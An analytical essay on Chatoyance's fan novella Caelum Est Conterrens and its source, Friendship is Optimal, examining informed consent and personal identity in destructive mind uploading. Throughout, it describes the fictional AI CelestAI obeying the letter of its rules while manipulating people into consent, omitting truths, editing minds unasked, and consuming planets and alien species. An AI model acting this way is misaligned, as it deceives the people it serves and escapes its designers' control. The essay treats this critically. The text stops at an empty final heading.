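# Caelum Est Conterrens: Chatoyance's novella about consent, identity and an AI-run paradise

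## The novella, its author and the world it is set in

*Caelum Est Conterrens*, by Chatoyance, is a science fiction novella about a middle-aged woman in Berlin who must decide whether to let an artificial intelligence destroy her body and run her mind on a computer, where she would live as a pony. Chatoyance, a prolific author of fan fiction (stories by fans that use the characters and settings of existing works), began publishing it online in late 2012. The English title, "Heaven Is Terrifying", appears below the Latin one at the start of the text.

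The ponies come from *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, a cartoon series owned by the toy company Hasbro that began in 2010. It is set in Equestria, a land of talking ponies ruled by Princess Celestia. The series gained an unexpected following among adults, who call themselves bronies. Some of them wrote fiction, and in late 2012 a writer using the name Iceman published *Friendship is Optimal*. Chatoyance took her AI, her setting and much of her vocabulary from that story, and her novella is hard to follow without it.

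### Friendship is Optimal

TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal* page, part of a wiki where fans catalogue the plot devices of fiction, recounts Iceman's story. Hasbro wants to make money from the cartoon's adult fans, so it commissions an official online game, Equestria Online, from Hofvarpnir Studios. The studio is named after a magical horse in Norse myth, and TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal* page points out that the name combines the themes of its only two games, *The Fall of Asgard* and Equestria Online. For the first game, Hanna, the studio's chief executive and one of the world's leading experts on AI, built an AI called Loki. It showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and the studio switched it off.

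Hanna expects that someone will eventually build a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, and she wants to build a better one first. She builds CelestAI for Equestria Online, where it appears to players as Princess Celestia, and gives it the single goal of satisfying people's values through friendship and ponies. A person's values are whatever that person actually cares about. CelestAI works out what they are and satisfies them, without ranking them or disapproving of any.

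CelestAI can satisfy a person's values far more completely if that person's mind runs on its hardware, so it invents a way to upload human brains. The process, called emigration in the story, destroys the body. Many of the first emigrants are terminally ill, but others follow for more ordinary reasons. David, a lonely young man with no luck in dating, becomes the unicorn Light Sparks and has a romance with Butterscotch, a game character whom CelestAI upgrades to a full mind. Lars, who finds ponies girlish, backs the uploading business because it will make him rich, but his money loses its value as the people who might have sold him things leave for Equestria. He emigrates too, as Hoppy Times.

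Society starts to break down as people in essential but unrewarding jobs emigrate to Equestria. CelestAI also removes its competition. It terminates another AI, created by accident by a depressed programmer, that was about to release a plague that would have forced every human face into something like a smile. It deletes copies of Hanna's research from the internet and persuades programmers who might repeat the work to emigrate. Within a few decades the human species is extinct outside the computers. The last man on Earth refuses to upload and dies, and shortly afterwards CelestAI begins to turn the planet into computronium, matter arranged solely to compute. It then does the same to the solar system, the Milky Way and other galaxies so that Equestria can keep growing.

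According to TV Tropes, Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to research on AI and its safety. Gwern Branwen's review of the cartoon, *MLP*, describes the story's readers as split about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia.

### The rules CelestAI works under

Hanna put restraints on her AI. TV Tropes gives a reasonably clear outline of the rules, but it paraphrases them instead of quoting Iceman. This is a real limitation because the AI follows the letter of its instructions and disregards their spirit.

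CelestAI may not coerce anyone into uploading, but Hanna programmed it with a definition of coercion that covers only direct pressure. It can therefore arrange a person's circumstances until uploading looks like the best choice left. When Lars objects that this amounts to coercion, CelestAI replies that it doesn't under the definition it was given.

CelestAI must also obtain consent before it uploads anyone, but the person only has to say the right words and need not be informed or of sound mind. Lars gets drunk on a single virtual beer at an Equestria Experience centre, where people can try the game in full virtual reality or upload. The story suggests that CelestAI put a large dose of alcohol into his blood to make him easier to persuade. Most legal systems would throw out an agreement reached that way.

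A similar rule protects minds after uploading. CelestAI may alter a person's mind only if the person wants the change at a fundamental level and agrees to it aloud or in writing. Lars, now called Hoppy Times, is miserable for his first month in Equestria before he asks CelestAI to make him enjoy being a pony. He then complains that it should have steered him towards that request, and realises that it has just done so. CelestAI makes other changes during the upload itself, so new arrivals can already walk on four legs, know the right social gestures and find ponies attractive. The spoken agreement to emigrate evidently covers these changes too.

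CelestAI will even let an uploaded person die, if the person asks and CelestAI is convinced that death would satisfy that person's values.

These protections apply only to humans, and here too CelestAI follows a programmed definition of "human". Late in Iceman's story, it finds an alien species that meets the definition, though most people would never call it human, and brings the aliens into Equestria. CelestAI treats species that don't meet the definition as raw material and breaks them down along with their planets. Hanna had limited what her AI could do to people but had not thought about the rest of the universe.

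The consent rule is the most important of these rules to Chatoyance's plot. Without it, an AI as powerful as CelestAI could take anyone it liked, and the novella would have no decision to follow.

### Chatoyance before the novella

Chatoyance had already written at great length about humans who become ponies. Her earlier stories belong to *The Conversion Bureau*, another shared setting based on the cartoon. According to Tropedia's page on *The Conversion Bureau*, the original premise is that the island of Equestria appears on a badly damaged Earth in the future. Its magic is lethal to humans, so Princess Celestia opens bureaus around the world where they can survive by becoming ponies.

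TV Tropes' *The Chatoverse* page describes Chatoyance's version, which ran to more than 800,000 words. A corporate world government run by 600 families controls a poisoned and overcrowded planet. Equestria rises from the Pacific and will overwrite the Earth within eight years, and nineteen billion people must drink a serum and become ponies or die. The wiki's contributors plainly dislike much of this work and accuse it of misanthropy and preaching, so their judgements need discounting, but their plot summaries show that she had already worked on many of the novella's concerns. Transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, runs through the stories. In *Teacup: Down on the Farm*, a convert has the memories of her hard human life erased, against advice, and learns by the end that the advice was right. Two of the stories feature artificial intelligence,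 and in one, *Phoenix In Hooves*, self-copying machines have eaten the Earth.

Chatoyance had treated consent differently in her Conversion Bureau stories. In several of them, pony militants convert people by force, sometimes with squirt guns full of serum. In one, the human fighters from a captured fort wake up cheerful and obedient. Another follows a group of forced converts who resent Celestia, and a complaint on the wiki is that Chatoyance shows them sympathetically only once they decide they were wrong. She could not use forced conversion in Iceman's world, where CelestAI has to get a person to say yes first.

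She could use the setting because Iceman had given other authors permission to do so, and he set up a group for their stories. Fans call the shared setting the Optimalverse, and it has grown well beyond these two works. Defoloce's *Always Say No* follows a former soldier whom CelestAI recruits after civilisation has all but collapsed, according to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal: Always Say No* page. *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* (Skyros, 2015) is about a man who worries that Hofvarpnir is building a general AI.

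One reader who commented on the opening chapters of Chatoyance's novella feared that she would change the personality of Iceman's CelestAI to suit her plot. Someone who was evidently Iceman replied that this was his main worry too, but that a different voice would not necessarily be a mistake. CelestAI would presumably tailor its speech to Síofra, the heroine, and he accepted as fair the criticism that it talked to everybody in the same way in his own story. He asked that CelestAI follow its programming to the logical conclusion.

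### Publication and title

Chatoyance published the novella in instalments, which readers commented on as they came out, and also put the text on her own website. The tenth chapter, "Her First Breath", covers the heroine's first day as a pony. A commenter in *Need help with an MLP fanfiction with a transhumanist theme*, a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, recalled that the last chapter is titled "Transequinism", a pony version of "transhumanism".

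In a comment under the first chapter, a reader named Lunae Lumen corrected the novella's Latin title. Chatoyance had evidently used "Conterentem", which is an accusative, but the verb *esse*, "to be", takes the nominative case on both sides. "Conterentem" would be wrong even in the accusative, because *caelum*, "heaven", is a neuter noun, and a neuter participle has the same form in both cases. Lunae Lumen proposed "Caelum Est Conterens". Chatoyance replied that her Latin was rusty, worried about having to change the cover art, and asked whether the verb should go last. Lunae Lumen answered that either order would do, though putting the verb at the end is a little more Roman and leaving it in the middle keeps the echo of "Friendship is Magic".

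She kept the echo and took the new ending, but the title now has a double r. This spelling is better because *conterrens* comes from a verb meaning to terrify, which matches the English subtitle, while *conterens* comes from one meaning to grind down or wear away.

### The plot and its point of view

Síofra Aisling is forty-six and lives in Berlin, where she hates her job and cannot stand her colleagues. She buys a PonyPad, the device for playing Equestria Online. The game's voice pronounces her Irish name correctly without being told how, which unsettled some early readers. As she becomes absorbed in the game, her kitchen counters fill with instant noodles and her work suffers, though one reader could not tell whether the game had caused this or she had already lived that way. She makes friends in the game, including the stallion Thunder Steed and a castle maid called Limeade, and tries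 the virtual reality of the Equestria Experience. She hesitates for a long time over emigration, unsure what it would mean and whether she can trust CelestAI. Eventually she walks past the plastic pony outside the centre, sits down in the chair and says she wants to emigrate. She wakes in a castle bedroom as Lavender Rhapsody, a pale mare with a red mane. She eats two astonishing meals, receives a first kiss from Thunder Steed, and at bedtime asks CelestAI whether she is still herself.

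By then the world around her has changed a great deal, mostly out of sight. In the tenth chapter, Chatoyance describes silvery roots that have spread through the rock kilometres beneath Europe and feed billions of nodes of computronium. These nodes run more than three million separate versions of Equestria, called shards. Some shards hold one uploaded person who has no interest in other humans. Many more hold families or groups of friends, and a few are whole cities of emigrants. In the most common kind, uploaded people live among created minds, ponies who were never human but are, according to the narrator, equal to the emigrants in every respect. The chapter's figures do not quite agree, since Chatoyance puts the minds within CelestAI at more than a hundred billion and, a paragraph later, the human-level minds living in the shards at more than a hundred million.

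Iceman's story moves between several characters and follows the AI from a game studio to past the edge of the galaxy. Its characters serve largely as examples. TV Tropes, for instance, reads Lars as showing how CelestAI could win over an ordinary man who cares about money and status. Chatoyance keeps the same AI and rules but follows one player. One reader of the early chapters thought this filled a gap in the original, which had never really shown how normal players become involved enough to consider emigrating.

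Staying with Síofra also keeps the alien civilisations that CelestAI will one day dismantle out of the reader's view. The question she faces is about her own life and whether to trust a voice that has been kind to her. Chatoyance still shows the machinery. "Her First Breath" opens at the end of the upload, as a silvery cable detaches from Síofra's skull and machinery freezes her emptied body, shatters it and bags the powder for compost. The chapter then describes the roots and the computronium underground before moving to a mare on a soft bed, who hears someone calling her name and smells flowers.

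## How CelestAI obtains consent

CelestAI cannot upload Síofra until she tells it that she wants to emigrate. In the novella's blurb, Chatoyance asks whether a middle-aged woman in love with a game can hope to understand what permanent uploading means, and whether she can trust the AI that offers it. By the time Síofra has to answer these questions, she has already spent a great deal of time with CelestAI.

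### From the PonyPad to the chair

Síofra is keen on Equestria Online from the start. One reader of the first chapter admitted to squealing with excitement along with her on her way home, and wondered whether that was wrong. Chatoyance includes part of a fictional user manual in the story, and another reader laughed at its promise of no in-app purchases.

The game then pronounces her name correctly, and two readers of the opening chapters argued about whether this was worrying. Listic thought that games are supposed to address their players, and that people who start a new game willingly accept whatever happens so that they can enjoy it. Speven Dillberg was not reassured. Getting the pronunciation right is a small feat, since speech software can look it up. Listic's remark matters more for consent, because a player who has sat down to enjoy herself is unlikely to ask what the game knows about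 her, or why.

CelestAI could know a lot about its players. In Iceman's story, according to TV Tropes, a player's pony copies the player's own gestures and speech, so CelestAI must be watching and listening through the PonyPad. It also runs every character in the game, though many players don't realise this at first. It steers players with badges and points, which work because people like to see a number rise. A reader called Genjen assumed that CelestAI adapts the game to each player in Chatoyance's version too. Síofra's game has a pause button, which is odd for an online game, and Genjen guessed that it was there because she valued it. Genjen's own PonyPad would presumably leave it out, to keep the sense of danger.

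CelestAI also tells Síofra to go to bed. One reader summed up the early chapters as "So manipulative and not". The advice is probably good, since she has a job to go to, and a company that only wanted her hours would have kept her playing. It also helps CelestAI, because Síofra learns that the princess cares more about her welfare than about the game, and she will need to believe this when the princess offers to destroy her body. She could have ignored the advice without much harm. Iceman's CelestAI answers suspicion of this sort of kindness by admitting that its friendship has a purpose and insisting that the friendship is no less real.

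Síofra's pony friends are harder to turn down. Thunder Steed and Limeade are both there when she wakes as Lavender Rhapsody, and in the tenth chapter Thunder Steed tells her how grateful he is "to finally have you here" and that his world is complete. Limeade wipes away a tear. If they already felt this way before the upload, refusing to emigrate would have meant disappointing two people who loved her. But in Iceman's story, Butterscotch gets a mind of her own only after David has emigrated, and CelestAI revises parts of her past. If Chatoyance's ponies work the same way, Síofra was confiding in CelestAI whenever she confided in Limeade, and the friends who hoped she would come were CelestAI, which wanted her consent. She would have to know which of these was true before she could decide how much their wishes should count.

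At the Equestria Experience she can try the life on offer and go home again, a chance most people don't get before an irreversible decision. If anything, the trial makes Equestria seem less impressive than it is. Lavender finds on waking that the virtual reality had not done CelestAI's appearance justice, and her first two meals overwhelm her. But a trial could not show her the changes to her own mind. She is astonished that her hooves feel as if she had always had them, and CelestAI explains that it made this change before waking her because she would not have valued learning to walk again. She also asks, only after emigrating, whether ponies have children and whether her own foals would be other emigrants. They would not, although some emigrants have chosen to be born again as foals because they were unhappy with their first childhood.

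CelestAI acknowledges that Síofra had "a tough time" deciding. Some of her doubts were evidently about whether the pony would be a copy or a mindless imitation, because Lavender dismisses both ideas on her first night and is ashamed of the fuss she made. CelestAI brings her to this point mostly with questions. It asks for her name and then her old name, and wonders aloud whether she really remembers her life, until she is annoyed enough to insist that she does. CelestAI then tells her that she has answered her own question. This conversation comes after the upload, but it gives a fair idea of how CelestAI gets a doubter to supply the conclusion herself.

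### CelestAI's account of the last minutes

Lavender's clear memories stop outside the centre, beside a plastic statue of Pinkie Pie, one of the cartoon's main characters. She has a faint impression of sitting down in the chair and of "something about having no money". She asks CelestAI what she was thinking at the end and whether she was scared or brave.

CelestAI replies that it does not know, because it was not yet connected to her mind and people seldom keep memories of the last few minutes, which the brain has had no time to consolidate. This is plausible, since people with concussion often forget the minutes before the blow for a similar reason. The machinery in the tenth chapter also copies a brain by recording its synapses, where such recent memories may have left no lasting trace.

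Lavender then asks whether she said anything. "No, you did not," CelestAI answers, adding that she was very quiet. A few sentences later, it tells her that she stated her wish to emigrate "in a clear and firm voice". These statements cannot both be literally true. The most charitable reading is that CelestAI thought she was asking about last words and did not count the request. Although it corrects the mistake almost at once and leaves Lavender with no false belief, its first answer omits the words that gave it permission to upload her.

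The rest of the account describes Lavender from the outside. She sat still briefly, lay back and took deep breaths. Her heart rate was up, but she did not clutch the arms of the chair "as some do", so CelestAI evidently accepts consent from people more frightened than she was. The account ends with the conclusion that she was probably afraid and therefore brave. Lavender has never thought of herself as brave and is not quite convinced.

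CelestAI hardly mentions its own part. It doesn't say what it told Síofra in those minutes, or whether it spoke to her at all. When Lavender says that one of the few things she remembers is something about having no money, which could be a trivial detail or a desperate reason for going, CelestAI compliments her on remembering so much and moves on. According to TV Tropes, Iceman's CelestAI rarely lies outright, since people might stop trusting it, and relies on exact wording and omission instead. Chatoyance's CelestAI does much the same here. It probably tells Lavender the truth, apart from that first "no", but it selects the details that make the decision look like hers alone.

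### Whether her consent is valid

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out a standard account of consent in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. On their view, a patient gives informed consent if she is competent to decide, receives a thorough disclosure, understands it, acts voluntarily and agrees to the procedure. Síofra seems competent. She is forty-six, she has thought about the matter for a long time, and there is no sign that she was drunk or confused. If CelestAI's account is right, she also agreed explicitly.

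CelestAI's disclosure is more doubtful. Courts in many places ask what a reasonable patient would want to know, which would surely include the fact that the procedure alters her mind. CelestAI repairs old injuries to Síofra's brain "as a matter of course", replaces the parts that all human brains share with its own improved version, and makes her feel at home in a new body. Her surprise on waking suggests that nobody had explained at least the last of these changes. One of the repairs restores the half of her sense of smell that she lost in a childhood bicycle accident. She is delighted, but a surgeon who restored a patient's sense of smell during a knee operation should still have asked first.

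The blurb's question about understanding has a close parallel in L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul argues that people cannot make some choices by imagining how things will turn out, because they cannot know what the new life is like until they are living it, and it may change what they care about. Her best-known example is a person deciding whether to become a vampire, whose vampire friends all recommend it. Becoming a pony fits this example very well, including the friends' encouragement, though Thunder Steed has never been human and cannot compare the two lives. It would be too strict to conclude that Síofra could not consent, since Paul makes the same point about having a first child, and patients consent to amputations without knowing what life afterwards will feel like. But a patient does need to understand the main facts, and for Síofra these include the changes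 to her mind.

The remaining issue is whether Síofra's consent is voluntary. Ruth Faden and Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguish three kinds of influence. Coercion uses a threat that the person cannot resist, which makes consent invalid. Persuasion offers reasons that the person can weigh, so consent remains valid. Manipulation changes the person's options, information or state of mind, and whether it invalidates consent depends on how hard it is to resist. CelestAI never seems to threaten Síofra, so the question is whether it persuades or manipulates her.

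### The comparison with Lars

In *Friendship is Optimal*, CelestAI manipulates Lars in all three of these ways. It limits his options by forcing him to visit an Equestria Experience centre to talk to it at all, and it affects his state of mind with the drink. It also doesn't tell him that it can make him enjoy being a pony until a bad month has made him want that, though he would have refused the offer at the start.

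His drunken agreement to upload is plainly invalid by the textbook's standard. Rachel's agreement is probably invalid too. She is a young girl in Iceman's story who runs away from an abusive mother to an Equestria Experience centre and becomes a pegasus called Almond Tart. Hospitals do not normally perform irreversible operations with only a child's consent, although few readers would want to send her home.

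Lars's later request is a harder case and closer to Síofra's. By then he knows what CelestAI can do to his mind and asks for it, so he meets most of the textbook's conditions. His consent looks sound only if we ignore how he came to want the change. CelestAI treats Síofra far better, and there is no sign that it made her unhappy to win her over. But it had a long time to influence what she wanted, and it did so effectively.

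### Whether she could have refused

CelestAI has a good defence. It could easily have taken Síofra by force, but it kept to its rule and waited for her to ask. Her life was bad, and it offered her a better one with friends in it. It used what it knew about what she wanted, but so does anyone who chooses a good present or tries to sell a house. Nobody thinks a marriage proposal is invalid because the suitor knew what the answer would be. If life in Equestria is as good as her first day there, it would have been unkind not to make the offer persuasive.

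Lavender has no complaints either, but her approval means little because CelestAI worked on her mind before she gave it. Lars also ends up enjoying himself.

CelestAI can do much more with its predictions than an ordinary suitor can. Suppose that some ways of putting the offer to Síofra would get a yes and others a no. A human recruiter would try one or two and could easily fail, so her answer would depend a good deal on whether the offer suited her. An AI that can predict her responses can pick an approach that gets a yes before it says anything. Her agreement then shows only that such an approach existed. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI in Iceman's story could arrange events so that almost anybody would agree to upload, however reluctant they were at first. The approach need not be truthful. CelestAI wins David over by telling him that attractive women at college chase a small group of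 "bad boys", which TV Tropes notes the story doesn't present as necessarily true.

Some people in this setting do refuse. The last man on Earth dies without uploading, and in Defoloce's *Always Say No*, according to TV Tropes, the former soldier Greg keeps trying to resist CelestAI even while he helps it reach people who want to emigrate. But holding out takes unusual stubbornness, and a person has to refuse every time, while CelestAI needs only one yes. Refusing also became harder for Síofra. At first she could have put the PonyPad away and lost only an evening's fun. Later, if leaving the game meant leaving its characters, she would have lost her friends there and been left with her colleagues.

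Her decision may still have been her own. In a 1969 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to make a certain choice and is ready to force him. Jones makes the choice for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done anything else, yet he still seems responsible for his choice. By the same reasoning, Síofra's yes could be her own even if CelestAI would never have let her escape, provided she would have said it without any steering. But CelestAI did step in, by talking to her from the early chapters onward, and her long hesitation suggests that a plain description of emigration might not have persuaded her.

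An adviser with nothing to gain could have helped to settle this. American transplant hospitals, for example, must provide an independent advocate for anyone who offers to be a living kidney donor. Hanna built nothing similar into her AI. According to a post on the forum for the Eldraeverse, a different science fiction setting, the AI there would also gladly satisfy people's values with ponies, but under "rather tighter consent rules". Such a rule might have given Síofra someone to talk to besides the friends she made in the game, who all lived inside CelestAI.

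## What is uploaded, and whether Síofra survives

CelestAI can begin the procedure once Síofra has said that she wants to emigrate. Chatoyance describes it at the start of the tenth chapter, while Síofra is unconscious, so readers know much more about it than Lavender does.

### From brain to pony

The machinery burns the hair and skin off the top of Síofra's head to sterilise it, then enters through a hole in the skull. Billions of fine tubes fill the space inside, each ending in a ring of much finer wires. The wires grow along the branches of her nerve cells until they find a synapse, the junction where one cell signals to the next, and record it. The tubes draw off the debris as they go. After ten hours, a metal sculpture of a brain has replaced her own.

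Chatoyance calls the body left behind an "empty". The machinery shatters it at below 70 kelvins (about minus 200 degrees Celsius), sifts out the metal for reuse and leaves the rest for compost. Nobody could revive Síofra after this if the upload went wrong.

CelestAI then edits the recording. To make Lavender take up less memory, it replaces the parts common to all human brains with an improved version called Human.OS. Saving memory need not do any harm by itself. A storage company can keep one copy of a film that a thousand customers have uploaded, and none of them will notice. But Human.OS leaves out "countless flaws and errors and extravagances and evolutionary dead ends", so it can't work quite as Síofra's brain did. CelestAI also has to decide which parts of her are common to everyone and which are her own. All people feel fear, for example, but how easily Síofra gets frightened is part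 of her character, and an improved fear response might change it.

CelestAI next makes the repairs, with no earlier recording of Síofra to copy from. Smell probably works much the same way in everybody, so general knowledge of brains would be enough to restore it. But if a memory were lost, CelestAI could only leave the gap or make something up.

Finally, CelestAI connects the edited mind to a pony body and starts the mind running. Lavender can already use the body. When Thunder Steed embraces her, she instinctively lays her neck across his back.

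### What she asked for

CelestAI reports only one request, Síofra's spoken wish to emigrate. She had already tried Equestria in virtual reality, so it is fair to say she was asking for the pony body too. She would probably have asked to be able to walk in it, if anyone had brought that up.

CelestAI made the other changes on its own initiative. Most people would be glad of the repairs. Human.OS is harder to describe as a favour to Síofra, since CelestAI is the one that benefits from the memory saved. The most troubling change is to her feelings. CelestAI made sure that she would not feel "uncomfortable with or alien to" her new form, and it may have gone further. Thunder Steed's musky scent makes her heart beat faster, "though she knew not why". She was already fond of him, but a human woman would not normally respond this way to the smell of a stallion. Chatoyance's CelestAI seems to make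 new arrivals find ponies attractive, as Iceman's does.

The loss of her last few minutes as a human, on the other hand, was nobody's choice.

### The question at bedtime

When Lavender asks at bedtime whether she is really still herself, CelestAI leads her to answer it herself by asking about her past. Lavender says she has been comparing her two lives all night and remembers everything except the moments after the plastic Pinkie Pie. "You remember your own life do you?" says CelestAI. Lavender insists that she does, and CelestAI gives her no other answer.

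CelestAI never sets out an argument, but Lavender's reply settles the matter only if something like this is true:

1. Anyone who remembers Síofra's life as her own is Síofra.
2. Lavender remembers Síofra's life as her own.
3. Therefore, Lavender is Síofra.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But suppose the wires had recorded every synapse without damaging any, and Síofra had gone home to Berlin. CelestAI could still have made Lavender from the recording. Lavender would have given the same answers at bedtime and been just as sure of them, and so would the woman in Berlin. If remembering Síofra's life were enough to make someone Síofra, the two would be the same person, even though they would be living separate lives, one in a castle and the other in Berlin.

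In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) uses a case like this in an argument that destructive uploading is a form of death. A machine scans Dave without harming him, which leaves a biological Dave and a digital one. Most people would say the biological one is Dave and the digital one is a copy. But if the digital one is only a copy while the original lives, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into Dave. Some philosophers accept that it could, because they think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. On their view, Lavender is Síofra partly because the machinery destroyed Síofra's biological body, leaving no closer candidate.

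### Whether memory is enough

The premise about memory is close to John Locke's seventeenth-century theory in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. For Locke, a person is a thinking being that can consider itself the same being at different times, and it remains the same person as far back as it is conscious of its past. A change in what it is made of doesn't make it a different person, just as a change of clothes doesn't make one man into two. Locke even imagines a crude sort of uploading, in which someone's little finger is cut off and her consciousness goes with it. The finger would then be the person, and the rest of the body would be no concern of hers, even if it lived on with its own consciousness.

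This suits Lavender very well, and the word "empty" also suggests a person who has moved out. But the wires only record what is there, and the tubes move only debris.

Locke saw no reason why a mind could not remember as its own an act that someone else had done. He trusted God's goodness to prevent serious mistakes of this kind. Lavender has to trust CelestAI, which in Iceman's story revises the past of a character it has created.

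Locke held that consciousness makes someone the same person over time. Joseph Butler objected in *Of Personal Identity* (1736) that consciousness of being the same person presupposes that one is the same person, and so cannot explain it. The objection is often put as the claim that we can remember only our own experiences. If I seem to remember somebody else's wedding from the bride's point of view, I am mistaken. CelestAI's question about "your own life" has the same fault, because it assumes that the life was Lavender's. We could say instead that Lavender *seems* to remember Síofra's life, which is plainly true, but a copy made while Síofra was alive would seem to remember it too.

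Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), agreed with Butler and added that if consciousness could pass from one being to another, "two or twenty" of them could be the same person. CelestAI could presumably run twenty Lavenders. Reid thought that Locke had confused identity with the evidence for it, and this distinction gives CelestAI a more modest defence. Lavender's memories may not make her Síofra, but they could still be good evidence that she is. They would be excellent evidence in Berlin, where nobody can put one person's memories into another, but they are much weaker evidence inside CelestAI, because it can do exactly that.

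Lavender says she has been checking herself all day. Butler would have thought this pointless, because she can test her memories only against other memories. He concluded that we must simply trust our memories. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts memory in general, but Lavender has a specific reason to doubt hers, since she knows that CelestAI has just rebuilt her mind.

### Parfit's teletransporter

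In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a man who travels to Mars by Teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica, including the cut from that morning's shave. He was nervous beforehand, but his wife reassured him that she had often made the trip and there was nothing wrong with her. Like Lavender's, her assurance doesn't show that she survived, since a replica would have said the same. Years later, a new scanner leaves the man alive on Earth with a fatally damaged heart. He talks over an intercom to his replica, who promises to look after his family and finish his book.

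Parfit also has an answer to Butler. Suppose surgeons copy some of Paul's memories into Jane's brain, and Jane then seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, a city she has never visited. Parfit calls this a quasi-memory because Jane seems to remember an experience, somebody had that experience, and it caused her apparent memory in the right kind of way. Jane can therefore have a quasi-memory of Paul's experience without being Paul.

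CelestAI's argument works better with quasi-memories. Lavender has quasi-memories of nearly all of Síofra's life, and she seems to have kept Síofra's affections and many of her beliefs. According to Parfit's psychological theory, which develops Locke's, Lavender is Síofra if overlapping chains of such connections join them, the connections have the right kind of cause, and no one else is connected to Síofra in the same way. Philosophers who accept any reliable cause can say that Síofra survived, but those who require the normal cause, a living brain, must say that she died in the chair.

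The chains are needed because people forget things. Reid described a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten a beating he received as a boy, which the officer still remembered. On Locke's theory, the general both is and is not the boy. Chains of memory solve this problem by linking the general to the boy through the officer.

Only a faint impression or two of what Síofra thought in her last minutes reached Lavender. During those minutes, she was a little like the man left on Earth, with a successor who would carry on from an earlier point. It would be silly to mourn her for this alone, since heavy drinkers lose whole evenings in the same way. But Lavender may still acquire a false memory of the chair. Parfit describes a climber who falls and is knocked unconscious, is later told what his companion shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards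 seems to remember hearing it. Similarly, if Lavender ever pictures herself lying back bravely, the image will come from CelestAI's account.

Parfit does not think there is a hidden fact about whether the man on Mars is the original or a replica. He compares people to clubs. If a club stops meeting and some of its members later start a club with the same name and rules, we can ask whether it is the same club, but there may be nothing left to find out once we know who met and when. He thinks the same is true of people unless each of us has something like a soul, and he sees no good evidence that we do. If he is right, Síofra could have known everything about the upload without knowing whether to call the result herself or a copy.

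He also argues that Síofra need not have worried so much about whether she would survive. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines surgeons transplanting the two halves of a dying man's brain into the bodies of his two identical brothers. Both patients wake up believing they are him. If only one half had survived, most of us would say that he had survived, so it would be strange to call the operation fatal because both halves did. Yet he cannot be identical to two different people. Parfit concludes that psychological connection is what matters, and a person can have that connection to more than one successor.

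By this reasoning, even a copy made while Síofra lived would give her most of what she wanted from survival. This is hard to accept, and Parfit (1987) admitted that he would find it hard if he were the man left on Earth.

On Parfit's view, the editing matters more than the destruction of the body. His replica on Mars is exact, while Lavender has a different Human.OS, different senses and different instincts. Parfit imagines surgeons replacing more and more of a person's cells with cells like Greta Garbo's, until nothing of the original is left. He thinks that somewhere along the way, there stops being an answer to whether it is still the same person. Lavender is probably close to the beginning of such a series, because she still has Síofra's memories and friends. The Eldraeverse post about Iceman's story describes its uploaded humans as "recognizably descended from their previous iterations",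 which seems about right for Lavender too.

### Fast and slow uploading

Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload is conscious from the question of whether it is the same person as the original. Chatoyance answers the first by showing Lavender's experiences from the inside, so Lavender is right that she is not a "P-Zombie", a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing. She is also not a "Chinese Room", a reference to John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. But an identical twin can be conscious without being you, so Lavender could have all these experiences and still not be Síofra.

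Chalmers's main argument for survival starts with a slow upload. Each month, surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with circuits that do exactly the same job, and after a hundred months none of the original is left. It is hard to believe that any single month's replacement kills him. If one per cent seems enough to kill him, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time, and then anyone who says that Dave dies must explain why the ordinary loss of neurons doesn't kill people. Chalmers then speeds up the process to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is not obvious why an instantaneous replacement would kill him.

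Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing it, and he considers gradual uploading the safest kind. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that teletransportation is survival and 31 per cent the view that it is death.

Síofra's upload looks more like a slow scan followed by a copy than like gradual replacement. It does resemble gradual replacement in that it takes ten hours and the wires grow to "mimic the form and function of living cells", and Chalmers sees no difference in principle between replacing a brain over hours and over years. But in his best case, the brain keeps working and the person stays conscious throughout, as each new part takes over from the old one. Síofra is evidently asleep, and nothing in the chapter shows the metal brain thinking. CelestAI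 also edits the recording before it starts running Lavender, and the metal goes back for reuse.

CelestAI replaces most of Síofra's mind before Lavender has her first thought, which also makes it harder to argue that Síofra survives. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete change in how her mind works, but he is most confident of this if the change happens one part at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last.

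### The narrator's answer

After the bedtime conversation, the narrator states flatly that Lavender "wasn't a copy" and that she is herself, only with hooves and better senses. Readers could take this as Chatoyance's ruling that Síofra survives, which nobody could disprove because the story is hers.

But the narrator is following Lavender's thoughts here. The passage begins by calling CelestAI right "by anything she could think of to define things", which limits the claim to what Lavender can think of. A few lines later, the narrator says CelestAI can "only do good things", then corrects this to satisfying things. Lavender is surely persuading herself, and the denial that she is a copy is probably part of that.

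The chapter's opening is better evidence for survival, because the narrator describes machinery that Lavender can't see. Before the upload is finished, the narrator calls the brain in the chair "the biological Lavender Rhapsody", as though the woman and the mare were one person in two forms. Chatoyance may well believe that they are, but the name is no reason for readers to agree. A narrator who thought Lavender was a new person could have described every step of the procedure the same way.

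Lavender's confidence that she is Síofra is very weak evidence that she is. An unedited copy would believe it too, so CelestAI need not have planted the belief. As Parfit remarks of his surgeons' patients, "who someone is cannot be shown by who he thinks he is". If Lavender had woken up feeling like a stranger in somebody else's life, that would have been some evidence that she was not Síofra. But CelestAI made sure in advance that her body would not feel strange, so its familiarity is not evidence either way. She also finds it odd that she doesn't mind CelestAI reading her thoughts, and she can't tell whether this is trust or editing.

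### Ordinary ageing

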